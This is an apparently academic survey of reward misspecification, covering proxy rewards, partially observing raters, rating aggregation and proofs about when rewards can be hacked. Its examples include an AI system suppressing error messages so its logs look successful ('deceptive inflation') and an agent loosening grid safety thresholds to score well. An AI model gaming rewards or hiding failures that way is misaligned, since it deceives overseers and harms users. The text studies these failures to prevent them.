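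Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. Optimising the proxy first raises utility to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy is highest at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

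In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for the loss to have no limit. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction then makes the state impossible or worse than u. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level.

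For example, let U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2, and let the proxy be s₁. Utility is −0.7 at (1, 1) but −20.1 at (5, −3), and it falls without limit as s₁ rises further. The loss is limited in the recommendation example because pushing an attribute below 0 increases its square, which uses up the resource instead of freeing it.

Both theorems depend on competition between attributes. Using British or American spelling takes no space from an answer's steps, so rewarding steps creates no pressure to change the spelling. The theorems also assume complete optimisation, and a system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would only have raised utility.

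One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the system hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If it can, a suitable proxy rises exactly as much as utility does. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the resource. Utility then rises over each interval, provided the interval is short enough and the system wastes none of the resource. If the system might waste some, the best guaranteed result is zero gain, which comes from switching it off immediately.

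### Raters who see only part of what happened

Human raters can also miss attributes. They may read a summary of what a system did, or a log, without seeing the actions themselves. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation O(y), forms a belief about what happened, and compares responses by their expected utility under that belief. Here a response includes everything the system did. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training of a reward model produces, up to a constant,

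r(y) = Σ B(y′ | O(y)) u(y′)

where the sum runs over all responses y′, and B(y′ | O(y)) is the probability that the rater gives to y′ after seeing O(y). All responses that look the same to the rater get the same reward. That reward is an average of their utilities, but the weights are the rater's beliefs and not the policy's probabilities. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, expected reward would equal expected utility. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

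One of their examples is a system that installs software and a rater who reads its log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the system can suppress the message so that the log looks as if no installation was tried. Suppose that not trying has a utility of 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −5. A rater who thinks that 10 per cent of silent logs hide a failure gives a silent log a reward of −0.5. Suppressing the error therefore raises the reward from −3 to −0.5 but lowers the utility from −3 to −5. With these invented utilities, hiding a failure lowers the reward only if the rater thinks that more than 60 per cent of silent logs hide one. The researchers simulated their own version of the example, and the system stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

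A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater doubts silent logs, the system learns to print a long record proving its success, although the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour *overjustification* and the behaviour in the earlier example *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if the learned reward leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of the two compared with any truly optimal policy that the learned reward would not have chosen. The proof assumes that each response always produces the same observation.

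Developers who know the rater's beliefs can do better, but the comparisons still reveal only the average utility behind each observation. Suppose that a successful installation looks the same with and without suppressed errors, and the rater considers the two equally likely. Utilities of 5 and 5 then fit her choices as well as 1 and 9. A system that can see its own commands might assign 9 to the version with suppressed errors. In other cases, comparisons between different observations remove this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training gave a suboptimal policy. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

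Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs about features instead. They recall an experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew what the raters believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

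In this model, the rater scores an observation by multiplying each feature's value by how much of the feature she believes is present, then adding the results. If she gives 3 to code she thinks works and 5 to code she thinks both works and is readable, readability is worth 2. The developers can then add 2 for readable code even where she overlooked that feature. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every response are a linear combination of the features that raters believe they see in some set of observations. If no observation makes a rater suspect a suppressed error, her scores may not be enough to determine the value of that feature.

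This recovery requires measuring the response's actual features, so it does not contradict the rule that processing a reward cannot restore a lost distinction. It also requires a model of the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that developers cannot specify one exactly and suggest building an approximate one from large pretrained models. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test this suggestion.

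### Adding up marks

Even a grader who observes everything relevant can lose information by adding up marks c_j with weights w_j, as a rubric does:

r(y) = Σ w_j c_j(y)

If one response gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and another gets 2 and 4, both total 6 with equal weights. If each mark is a whole number from 0 to 5, the 36 possible pairs produce only 11 totals. Rubrics create the same kind of tie. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an answer that satisfies one essential item (1.0) earns as much as one that satisfies an important item (0.7) and an optional one (0.3).

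Whether the tie hides a difference in utility depends on what users need. If a point of accuracy is worth exactly as much as a point of clarity, the two responses are equally good and the tie is correct. For a question about a drug dose, the more accurate response is better. Weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity would rank it higher, with 3.2 against 2.8, but would also tie it with a response that gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity.

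Some preferences do not fit any weighted sum. Users may want a response that is reasonably good on both criteria and so prefer (3, 3) to both (4, 2) and (2, 4). But (3, 3) is halfway between the other two, so under any weights its total is halfway between theirs and cannot exceed both. A weighted sum assumes that a point on one criterion is always worth the same number of points on another, however good or bad the response already is.

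Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* what can go wrong when a proxy includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly. In their example, utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. The utility lost by maximizing the proxy depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a and b cannot be negative and a + b can be at most 10, the proxy is highest at (0, 10), where utility is 10 out of a possible 20. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, the proxy is highest at about (4.5, 8.9), where utility is 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

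Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes are bounded, some proxy that increases with every attribute drives utility to η or lower if and only if a point on the frontier has utility η or lower. In one of their examples, a system runs a restaurant using a proxy that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The proxy may still be highest where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely.

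This result is weaker than the one about omitted attributes. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, every incomplete proxy eventually does harm, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that a harmful complete proxy exists. They note that their result does not show how likely training is to produce one. A complete proxy also guarantees that optimisation ends on the frontier, so the system never gives up some of one attribute without gaining more of another.

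### Averaging over people

When people want different things, developers may define utility as the average over the population. If a share p_i of people give response y a utility of u_i(y), the average is

ū(y) = Σ p_i u_i(y)

Suppose everyone gives a mild response a utility of 5, while half the people give a divisive one 10 and the other half give it 0. Both averages are 5, so a reward equal to ū is the same for both. This hides the fact that the developers could raise the average to 7.5 by giving the divisive response to the people who like it and the mild one to everyone else.

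Reward models trained on comparisons do not in general learn ū. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey work that treats alignment as a voting problem, and identify the voting rule that ordinary training applies. The *Borda score* of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

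A Bradley-Terry reward that is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can give each response any number ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are their average win rates. This is because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward. Two responses therefore get the same reward exactly when they have the same Borda score.

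According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them, and critics object that this rewards blandness. The effect also depends on the other responses being compared. For example, suppose people always pick the response they value more, so the mild and divisive responses each win half of their direct comparisons. If everyone gives a third response a utility of 4, the mild response always beats it and the divisive one beats it half the time, so their average win rates against the other two responses are 75 and 50 per cent. If everyone instead gives the third response a utility of 6, the mild response always loses to it, and the rates are 25 and 50 per cent.

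With both alternatives in the pool, the mild and divisive responses tie. Adding one paraphrase of the response worth 4 puts the mild response ahead, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-copies because language models produce many wordings of the same answer. They also note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise majority votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule.

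*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how far a fitted reward can differ from average utility. In its example, people choose between a response and a fallback with utility 0 for everyone. The response has utility 1 for 70 per cent of people and −M for the other 30 per cent. With M = 10, its average utility is −2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority pick it 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never, so it wins 51 per cent of comparisons and gets a fitted reward of about +0.05. Raising M to 1,000 lowers the average utility to −299.3 but hardly changes the fitted reward, because the minority already rejected the response almost every time.

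For a simplified model with normally distributed data, Aouad and colleagues calculate that the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the average variance of her choices. People with strong preferences therefore have the least influence, since the variance is 0.25 when a person picks each of two responses half the time and below 0.0001 when her utilities for them differ by 10.

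No method can recover the average from such comparisons in every case. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that any pattern of departures is as common as its opposite. Under this assumption, the response that wins more than half of the comparisons has the higher average utility, and a 50–50 result means the averages are equal. Their *sign estimator* fits a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, even though the researchers did not impose symmetry.

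The sign estimator would not solve the example with the 70 and 30 per cent groups. The response wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the estimator also ranks it above the fallback. Departures from the average in that population are far from symmetric, and the choices contain almost no information about how much the minority would lose.

### Strength of preference

Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would supply some of the missing information. Such data are called *cardinal*, while data that record only which response is better are *ordinal*. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that the difference matters even when only one person's preferences count, because training has to make trade-offs between prompts.

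In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another model improves spelling and style on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable. The ordinal record counts each improvement as one win, so it puts improvements of 100 and 0.2 in the same class.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons can choose the best available model for every set of preferences and every set of available models. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from how often raters choose each response, but nearly all raters would choose the corrected version of both the medical advice and the spelling, so the two frequencies would be similar. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

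The researchers instead asked raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. Raters reported that each one took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone.

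That result shows that the amounts contain consistent information the choices lack, but not that they measure utility. The raters did not actually pay, and the method assumes that money has the same value at every amount. To combine raters, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops generous raters from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

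### When a comparison is close to even

So far, raters have known their own preferences between the responses or the observations they saw. They may also have everything in front of them and still miss a difference because finding it takes too much effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley-Terry model. For a comparison z, let Δ be the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The log-odds of her choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other, are

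ℓ_z = η_z + β_z Δ_z

The multiplier β_z, which is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, measures how much attention a rater pays to the difference. The term η_z covers habits such as choosing the first response or the more familiar format.

Suppose η is 0. With a difference Δ of 0.1 and attention β of 1, the log-odds are 0.1, so raters choose the better response 52.5 per cent of the time. A difference of 5 with β = 0.02 gives the same percentage. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the values are close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. More votes would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but they could not show which explanation is true. The number of votes needed to find even the direction of the difference grows as 1/(βΔ)², so halving β quadruples it.

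Uneven attention can also put the final ranking in the wrong order when every majority is right. Suppose that responses A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and that raters notice B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. Multipliers of 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.05 for A against C give these results:

| Comparison | True difference | Log-odds | Share choosing the better response |
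|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

A's average win rate is 52.5 per cent, and B's is 54.9 per cent, the average of 47.5 and 62.2. The fitted reward follows the Borda score, so it ranks B above A, although A is better and wins their direct comparison.

Xing gives a test for such inconsistencies. If a single reward generated the choices, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons would add up to 0. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, also fail this test by more than sampling noise can explain. But a failure does not prove that attention was the cause, since mixing people with different preferences can also produce nonzero sums.

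Additional measurements can help distinguish a close comparison from a hidden difference. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Where raters looked also shifted their choices, as the term η describes. Judging what one sees is simpler than judging a long answer, so these signals may be less informative about language models.

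### What a tie can mean

Equal rewards and even votes can therefore have at least four explanations, each of which calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Two wordings of the same correct answer | Well-informed raters remain undecided, and a small improvement to either response decides the matter |
| A trade-off | Marks of (4, 2) and (2, 4) | The marks on separate criteria differ, and other weights break the tie |
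| Disagreement | A joke that half the readers enjoy and half dislike | Each rater makes the same choice again, but different raters choose differently |
| Ignorance | An installation with a suppressed error | The result changes when raters get the full record, more time or a better tool |

If each person votes only once, disagreement between people looks the same as individual indecision. The vote is even both when everyone chooses at random and when half the people firmly prefer each response. To tell these cases apart, developers need repeated votes and a record of who cast them. Two votes by the same person agree half the time if people choose at random, and always if their preferences are firm. Reversing the order of the responses the second time prevents a habit of picking the first one from looking like a firm preference.

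If a user considers (4, 2) and (2, 4) equally good, the trade-off is also a case of equal value, and the tie is correct for her. The separate marks still matter because the tie may be wrong for another user, or for the same user asking a different question. A tie can also have several explanations at once, as when half the raters have overlooked an error and the other half disagree about tone.

### Responses that cannot be ranked

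All four explanations assume that each response has some utility for each person. A critic can deny this. Suppose a grieving person asks whether she could have prevented a death, and receives one frank response and one consoling one. She may find neither better, and still find neither better if the frank one becomes slightly kinder. If the two had been equally good, that improvement would have made the frank one better. On this view they are therefore *incomparable*, and no single utility function describes her preferences.

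The same behaviour could come from being unable to tell the options apart, as with the cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar. To rule this out, the improvement must be large enough for her to see plainly that the new version is better. She must also have had all the relevant information and enough time, or she may be hesitating out of ignorance. Asking how much she would pay would not resolve the question, since a person can name an amount without having a settled view. Whitfill and Slocum assume that preferences are complete, which the critic denies.

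The model must respond somehow, so developers need to give two responses some relative reward, but having to choose does not show that one is at least as good as the other. A better approach uses a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and counts one response as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

Suppose the frank response scores 4 for honesty and 2 for comfort, and the consoling response scores 2 and 4. Any weight on honesty from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, with the rest on comfort. At 0.3, the frank response has a utility of 2.6 and the consoling one 3.4. At 0.7, these values are reversed, so neither response is better under every reasonable weight. Raising both of the frank response's scores by 0.2 improves it under every weight, but at 0.3 the consoling response still leads by 3.4 to 2.8.

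The idea of merging still applies after this change. A careless response with marks of (1, 1) is worse than the frank one under every reasonable weight, so a reward that gives both the same score loses a real distinction. Measures that need a single utility function become ranges. For example, if a reward class contains the frank and careless responses with equal probability, its mean utility lies between 1.8 and 2.2, depending on the weight.

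## When a reward that ignores distinctions is safe to maximise

A reward can ignore a distinction and still be safe to maximise. Suppose the developers of the repair model gave a 1 to the sound repair A and the clumsy repair B, and a 0 to the other four responses. This reward ignores the difference between A and B, but it looks safe because users prefer either repair to any of the other responses. Whether it is safe depends on which policies training can reach.

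### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define safety for a proxy, a utility and a set of policies Π. Write J_r(π) for the expected reward of policy π and J_u(π) for its expected utility. The proxy r and the utility u are a *hackable pair* on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

J_r(π′) > J_r(π) and J_u(π′) < J_u(π)

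In words, switching from π to π′ raises expected reward and lowers expected utility. If Π contains no such policies, the pair of reward and utility functions is *unhackable*, and no series of reward-raising steps within Π can leave users worse off than at the start. The definition makes no assumption about the route training takes because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, researchers understand that route poorly and its results vary widely.

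Two kinds of unhackable proxy are uninteresting. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy in Π the same expected reward, so switching policies can't increase expected reward. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all the policies exactly as utility does, so it ignores no distinction in that ranking.

A *simplification* lies between these extremes. The proxy r is a simplification of u on Π if, for all π and π′ in Π,

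J_u(π) < J_u(π′) implies J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π′)

J_u(π) = J_u(π′) implies J_r(π) = J_r(π′)

and at least two policies have equal expected reward but unequal expected utility. In words, a simplification turns some strict preferences into ties and never reverses or adds one. Every simplification is unhackable, but an unhackable proxy may also prefer one of two policies that are equally good, which a simplification may not do.

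### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The utility of a choice is the total value of the cleaned rooms. The attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen either 2 or 3. The proxy counts the cleaned rooms, so it gives each room a value of 1.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | Utility if the kitchen is worth 2 | Utility if the kitchen is worth 3 |
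|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy is a simplification, because the worst pair of rooms is worth 2.5 and the best single room is worth 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers utility from 3 to 2.5. At the boundary, where the kitchen is worth exactly 2.5, the two choices are equally good but the proxy still scores two rooms higher, so it is unhackable but no longer a simplification.

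If the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, a proxy can also leave out the kitchen and count only the attic and bedroom without being hackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which has a higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that a proxy may omit details if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it keeps.

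Omitting a room worth less than each kept room can still be unsafe when the kept rooms differ in value. For example, if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 2, 1.5 and 1, a proxy that omits only the kitchen scores the attic alone at 2 and the bedroom and kitchen together at 1.5, although together they are worth 2.5. The proxy reverses the true order because the kitchen's value of 1 exceeds the gap of 0.5 between the attic and bedroom. Skalse and colleagues know of no simple rule that covers every case. The exact test is whether the proxy and utility rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

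### From single responses to lotteries

The simplest policies for a prompt always give the same response. In the repair example, the responses A to F have utilities of 10, 6, −4, 0, 3 and −5, and the test reward gives a 1 to A, B and C. This reward is not a simplification even on the six simplest policies, because switching from the partial repair E to the deceptive code C raises the reward from 0 to 1 but lowers utility from 3 to −4.

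The reward given only for A and B is a simplification on the same six policies. It reverses no preference, because A and B have higher utility than the other four responses, and it cannot break a tie, because no two responses have equal utility.

For single responses in general, a proxy is a simplification exactly when r(y) = g(u(y)) for some function g that never decreases and gives at least two different utilities the same reward. Utility must therefore determine reward, whereas the factorisation test checks whether reward determines utility. Reward must also never fall when utility rises.

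A language model, however, spreads its probability over many responses, so its policy is a lottery. Compare two policies under the reward for A and B:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| E for certain | 0 | 3 |
| A half the time and F half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises reward and lowers utility, so the pair is hackable once lotteries are possible. The same problem arises with the cleaning robot. If the kitchen is worth 2, always cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy value of 1 and a utility of 2. Always cleaning the attic, and adding the bedroom one day in five, gives a proxy value of 1.2 and a utility of 1.3.

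### Why lotteries rule out nearly every proxy

Skalse and colleagues prove in their main theorem that such examples are unavoidable when a set of policies Π contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions must then order all the policies in Π alike. The set of all policies contains an open set, since a policy that gives every response some probability can shift a little in any direction.

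For a single prompt, the proof needs only that expected reward and expected utility are linear in the response probabilities. Let v(y) be a small change in the probability of each response y, where the changes sum to 0. Expected reward then changes by r·v = Σ r(y) v(y), and expected utility changes by u·v = Σ u(y) v(y).

1. Suppose that some change v leaves expected reward alone, so r·v = 0, but alters expected utility. Either v or its opposite lowers utility, and both are available in an open set. Take the one that lowers it.
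2. Since r is not trivial, some other change w raises expected reward. Add a small multiple εw to v. Expected reward now rises by ε(r·w). If ε is small enough, the change in utility, u·v + ε(u·w), is still negative, so the pair is hackable.
3. In an unhackable pair, therefore, every change with r·v = 0 also has u·v = 0. By linear algebra, there must be a fixed number a with u·v = a(r·v) for every v. The number a cannot be 0, because u is not trivial, and it cannot be negative, because raising reward would then lower utility. So a is positive, and the two functions order all policies alike.

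The reward for A and B illustrates the first two steps. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.30 and an expected utility of 0.90. Moving 0.10 of probability from A to B leaves expected reward unchanged and lowers expected utility by 0.40. Moving 0.01 from F to A then raises expected reward by 0.01 and expected utility by 0.15. Together, the moves raise expected reward to 0.31 and lower expected utility to 0.65.

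Step 3 also implies that u(y) = a r(y) + b for every response y, where a > 0. The proxy must be a rescaling of utility, as Celsius is of Fahrenheit. Therefore, when lotteries are possible, any non-constant reward that gives the same value to two responses of unequal utility is hackable.

A reward can also fail this condition without merging any responses. Suppose three responses have utilities 0, 1 and 3 and rewards 0, 2 and 3, the numbers from the earlier example of a strictly increasing change. The reward keeps the responses distinct and in the same order, but it ranks the middle response above an even lottery between the worst and the best, whereas utility ranks the lottery higher.

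In tasks with many steps, expected reward is linear in the *visit counts*, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. It is not linear in the action probabilities, because an early action affects which situations arise later. Skalse and colleagues prove that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts, so the argument also applies here. For a single prompt, the visit counts are the response probabilities.

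The theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded, because the policies whose expected reward is within some fixed distance of the maximum contain an open set. Under the reward for A and B, a policy that gives A 95 per cent of the time and F otherwise has a reward of 0.95 and a utility of 9.25. Always giving B raises the reward to 1 but lowers the utility to 6. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies. It still applies when the KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, because the limit permits every sufficiently small change, including a scaled-down version of the move from A to B.

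### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that an interesting unhackable proxy always exists when only finitely many policies are available, as when a developer chooses between several finished models, but their theorem omitted a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to errors in a system's model of its environment, adds the missing condition. Under the corrected theorem, for any utility and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the utility.

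The proof starts with a proxy equal to utility and gradually changes it into the negative of utility, without ever making it trivial. By the end, every strict preference between policies has reversed. Since expected reward changes continuously, each preference has to become a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first new tie gives a proxy that differs from utility but reverses no preferences. In the repair example, lowering the reward for A from 10 to 6 creates a tie with B and leaves every other preference unchanged.

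Three policies that give A with probability 0, ½ and 1, and F otherwise, show why a line causes trouble. Any reward function ranks them in that order, in the opposite order or all equal, so a proxy must be equivalent to the true reward, hackable or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the omission as a minor oversight, because the condition is easy to meet.

A simplification is harder to find than an unhackable proxy because it must also give equal reward to any two policies of equal utility. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the available policies differ, and let k be the number of independent directions that separate policies of equal utility. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ d − 2.

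The theorem printed by Skalse and colleagues counts independent visit-count vectors instead of directions, which makes d too large by one. It therefore wrongly implies that two policies of unequal utility allow a non-trivial simplification, although the only possible tie would make the proxy trivial. Counting directions removes the error. For policies that each always give one response, the condition is then that the responses have at least three different utilities, because if there were only two, merging them would give every response the same reward.

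Requiring a proxy to have a certain structure can prevent simplification. Suppose each of the robot's three rooms is worth 1, and the proxy must also be a sum of room values. To keep the ties between single rooms, the proxy has to give all three the same value. If that value is positive, the proxy orders every choice as utility does, and if it is 0, the proxy is trivial because it ranks all choices equally. A tie in one case can also force ties in others. If a designer decides that the attic does not matter once the other two rooms are clean, the attic's value must be 0, so it cannot matter in any other case.

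The result for single responses applies to best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, because it compares responses one at a time. With the reward for A and B, it never discards a response in favour of a worse one with a higher reward, but it can still keep B and discard A, because their rewards are equal. Having finitely many options protects a trained model less. A computer stores probabilities to finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many policies, but these are so closely spaced that the harmful shift from A to B is still possible.

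### Is the definition too strict?

By this definition the reward for A and B is hackable, yet maximising it completely would give users a utility of at least 6, compared with 0.90 under the reference policy. The KL-penalised optimum also improves on the reference policy at every setting of the penalty. Under the reference policy, responses with a reward of 1 have an average utility of 7.33, and the others average −1.86. At β = 0.5, the optimum's expected utility is 5.1, and it approaches 7.33 as β goes to 0. The losses in the earlier examples came from particular switches that this kind of training would not make.

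Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A reward counts as hackable if it and the utility rank any two policies in opposite order, however unlikely training is to reach either policy. A robot that solved climate change without washing the dishes would have high utility and low reward, which makes the dishwashing reward hackable. But a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple behaviour with low reward and high utility. A model might behave this way early in training, leading developers to trust the proxy reward, and then get worse as its reward rises.

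A hackable pair therefore shows only that harm is possible. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

Narrowing the set of policies can make a hackable pair of reward and utility safe if it removes the directions in which reward rises while utility falls. With a pass/fail reward, the exact KL-penalised optima for a given reference policy differ only in their pass rate, so they lie on a line. In the repair example, increasing the flawed test reward along this line raises utility for the first reference policy but lowers it for the one that favours C. Real training may not stay on either line.

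Another way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a disagreement only if the two policies differ by more than ε on both measures. Its argument also works for rewards. Suppose that, after rescaling, every response's reward is within B of its utility. Then expected reward minus expected utility lies between −B and B for every policy, so switching policies changes this difference by at most 2B. Raising expected reward by more than B while lowering expected utility by more than B would change it by more than 2B, so no switch can do both.

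The best rescaling of the reward for A and B gives those two responses 8 and the others −1, so the largest error is 4. Raising the chance of a good repair by more than 4/9 therefore cannot lower expected utility by more than 4, whatever else changes. This guarantee is weak because E and F are in the same class even though their utilities differ by 8.

Developers can also stop optimising before further optimisation does harm. Suppose a model has three responses. An ordinary one has reward 0, utility 0 and starting probability 0.5. A good one has reward 1, utility 10 and starting probability 0.499. An exploit has reward 2 despite a utility of −50, and its starting probability is 0.001. The table gives the KL-penalised optimum for several values of λ = 1/β, where a larger λ means stronger optimisation.

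| λ | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.22 | −3.7 |
| No limit | 2 | −50 |

Reward rises throughout, but utility peaks near λ = 2. Developers who see only the reward cannot tell where to stop, so they need a separate estimate of utility. Skalse and colleagues likewise recommend training a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before releasing it.

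### How many bits a proxy must carry

If nothing limits optimisation, the proxy must be good enough to be safe when fully maximised. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about utility such a proxy needs. In their model, a designer fixes the proxy before the system has learned how its environment works. The system then learns this perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Utility and proxy both depend only on the outcome, which may be a long course of events. Utility lies between −1 and 1.

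The *mutual information* I(u; r) is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the utility function. Performance counts as catastrophic if its expected utility falls below a threshold t, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of utility would achieve. A policy chosen without that knowledge may be useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there.

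Two other quantities enter the bound. The baseline b describes a capable system that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. It is the average utility under the best such reward, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability p is the largest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. If the proxy avoids catastrophe, then

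I(u; r) ≥ (1/p) · KL(t ‖ b)

where KL(t ‖ b) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified case in the paper, every outcome gets a random label from 1 to L, and only outcomes with one label, unknown to the designer, are attainable. A safe proxy must therefore usually give the highest reward among the outcomes with each label to a safe one. This multiplies the information needed for one choice by L, which equals 1/p.

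These bits are different from the bits that a reward carries about a response. An observer can learn at most 1 bit from a pass/fail reward about which response the model gave, but a complete pass/fail rule for N outcomes can contain up to N bits about what people want. In the simplified case, utility is either 0 or 1, so a reward with two values can meet the bound if it assigns 1 to the right outcomes, and the bound is therefore no argument against coarse rewards.

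Marklund and colleagues apply the result to a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. If its reward counts outages, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, risking a much larger blackout. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and the total depends heavily on b. For KL(t ‖ b) to reach one terabyte with t = 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

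The theorem also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning the utility of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are not independent. For example, someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. The theorem further assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the environment makes possible.

Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells, with utility constant within each cell and independent between cells. The same bound then holds, with p as the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances, so that if one member of a cell is unattainable, the rest are too.

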